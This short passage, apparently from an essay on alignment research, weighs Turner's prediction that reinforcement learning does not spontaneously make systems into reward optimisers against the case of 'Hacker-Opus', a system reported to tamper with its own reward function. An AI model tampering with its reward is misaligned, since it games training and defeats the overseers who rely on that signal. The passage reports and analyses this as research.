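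Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimiser "spontaneously". Hacker-Opus, a system that would tamper with its own reward function, is the most serious challenge to that prediction so far. Whether its behaviour counts as spontaneous depends on how closely ordinary training resembles the hackable environments its developers chose.
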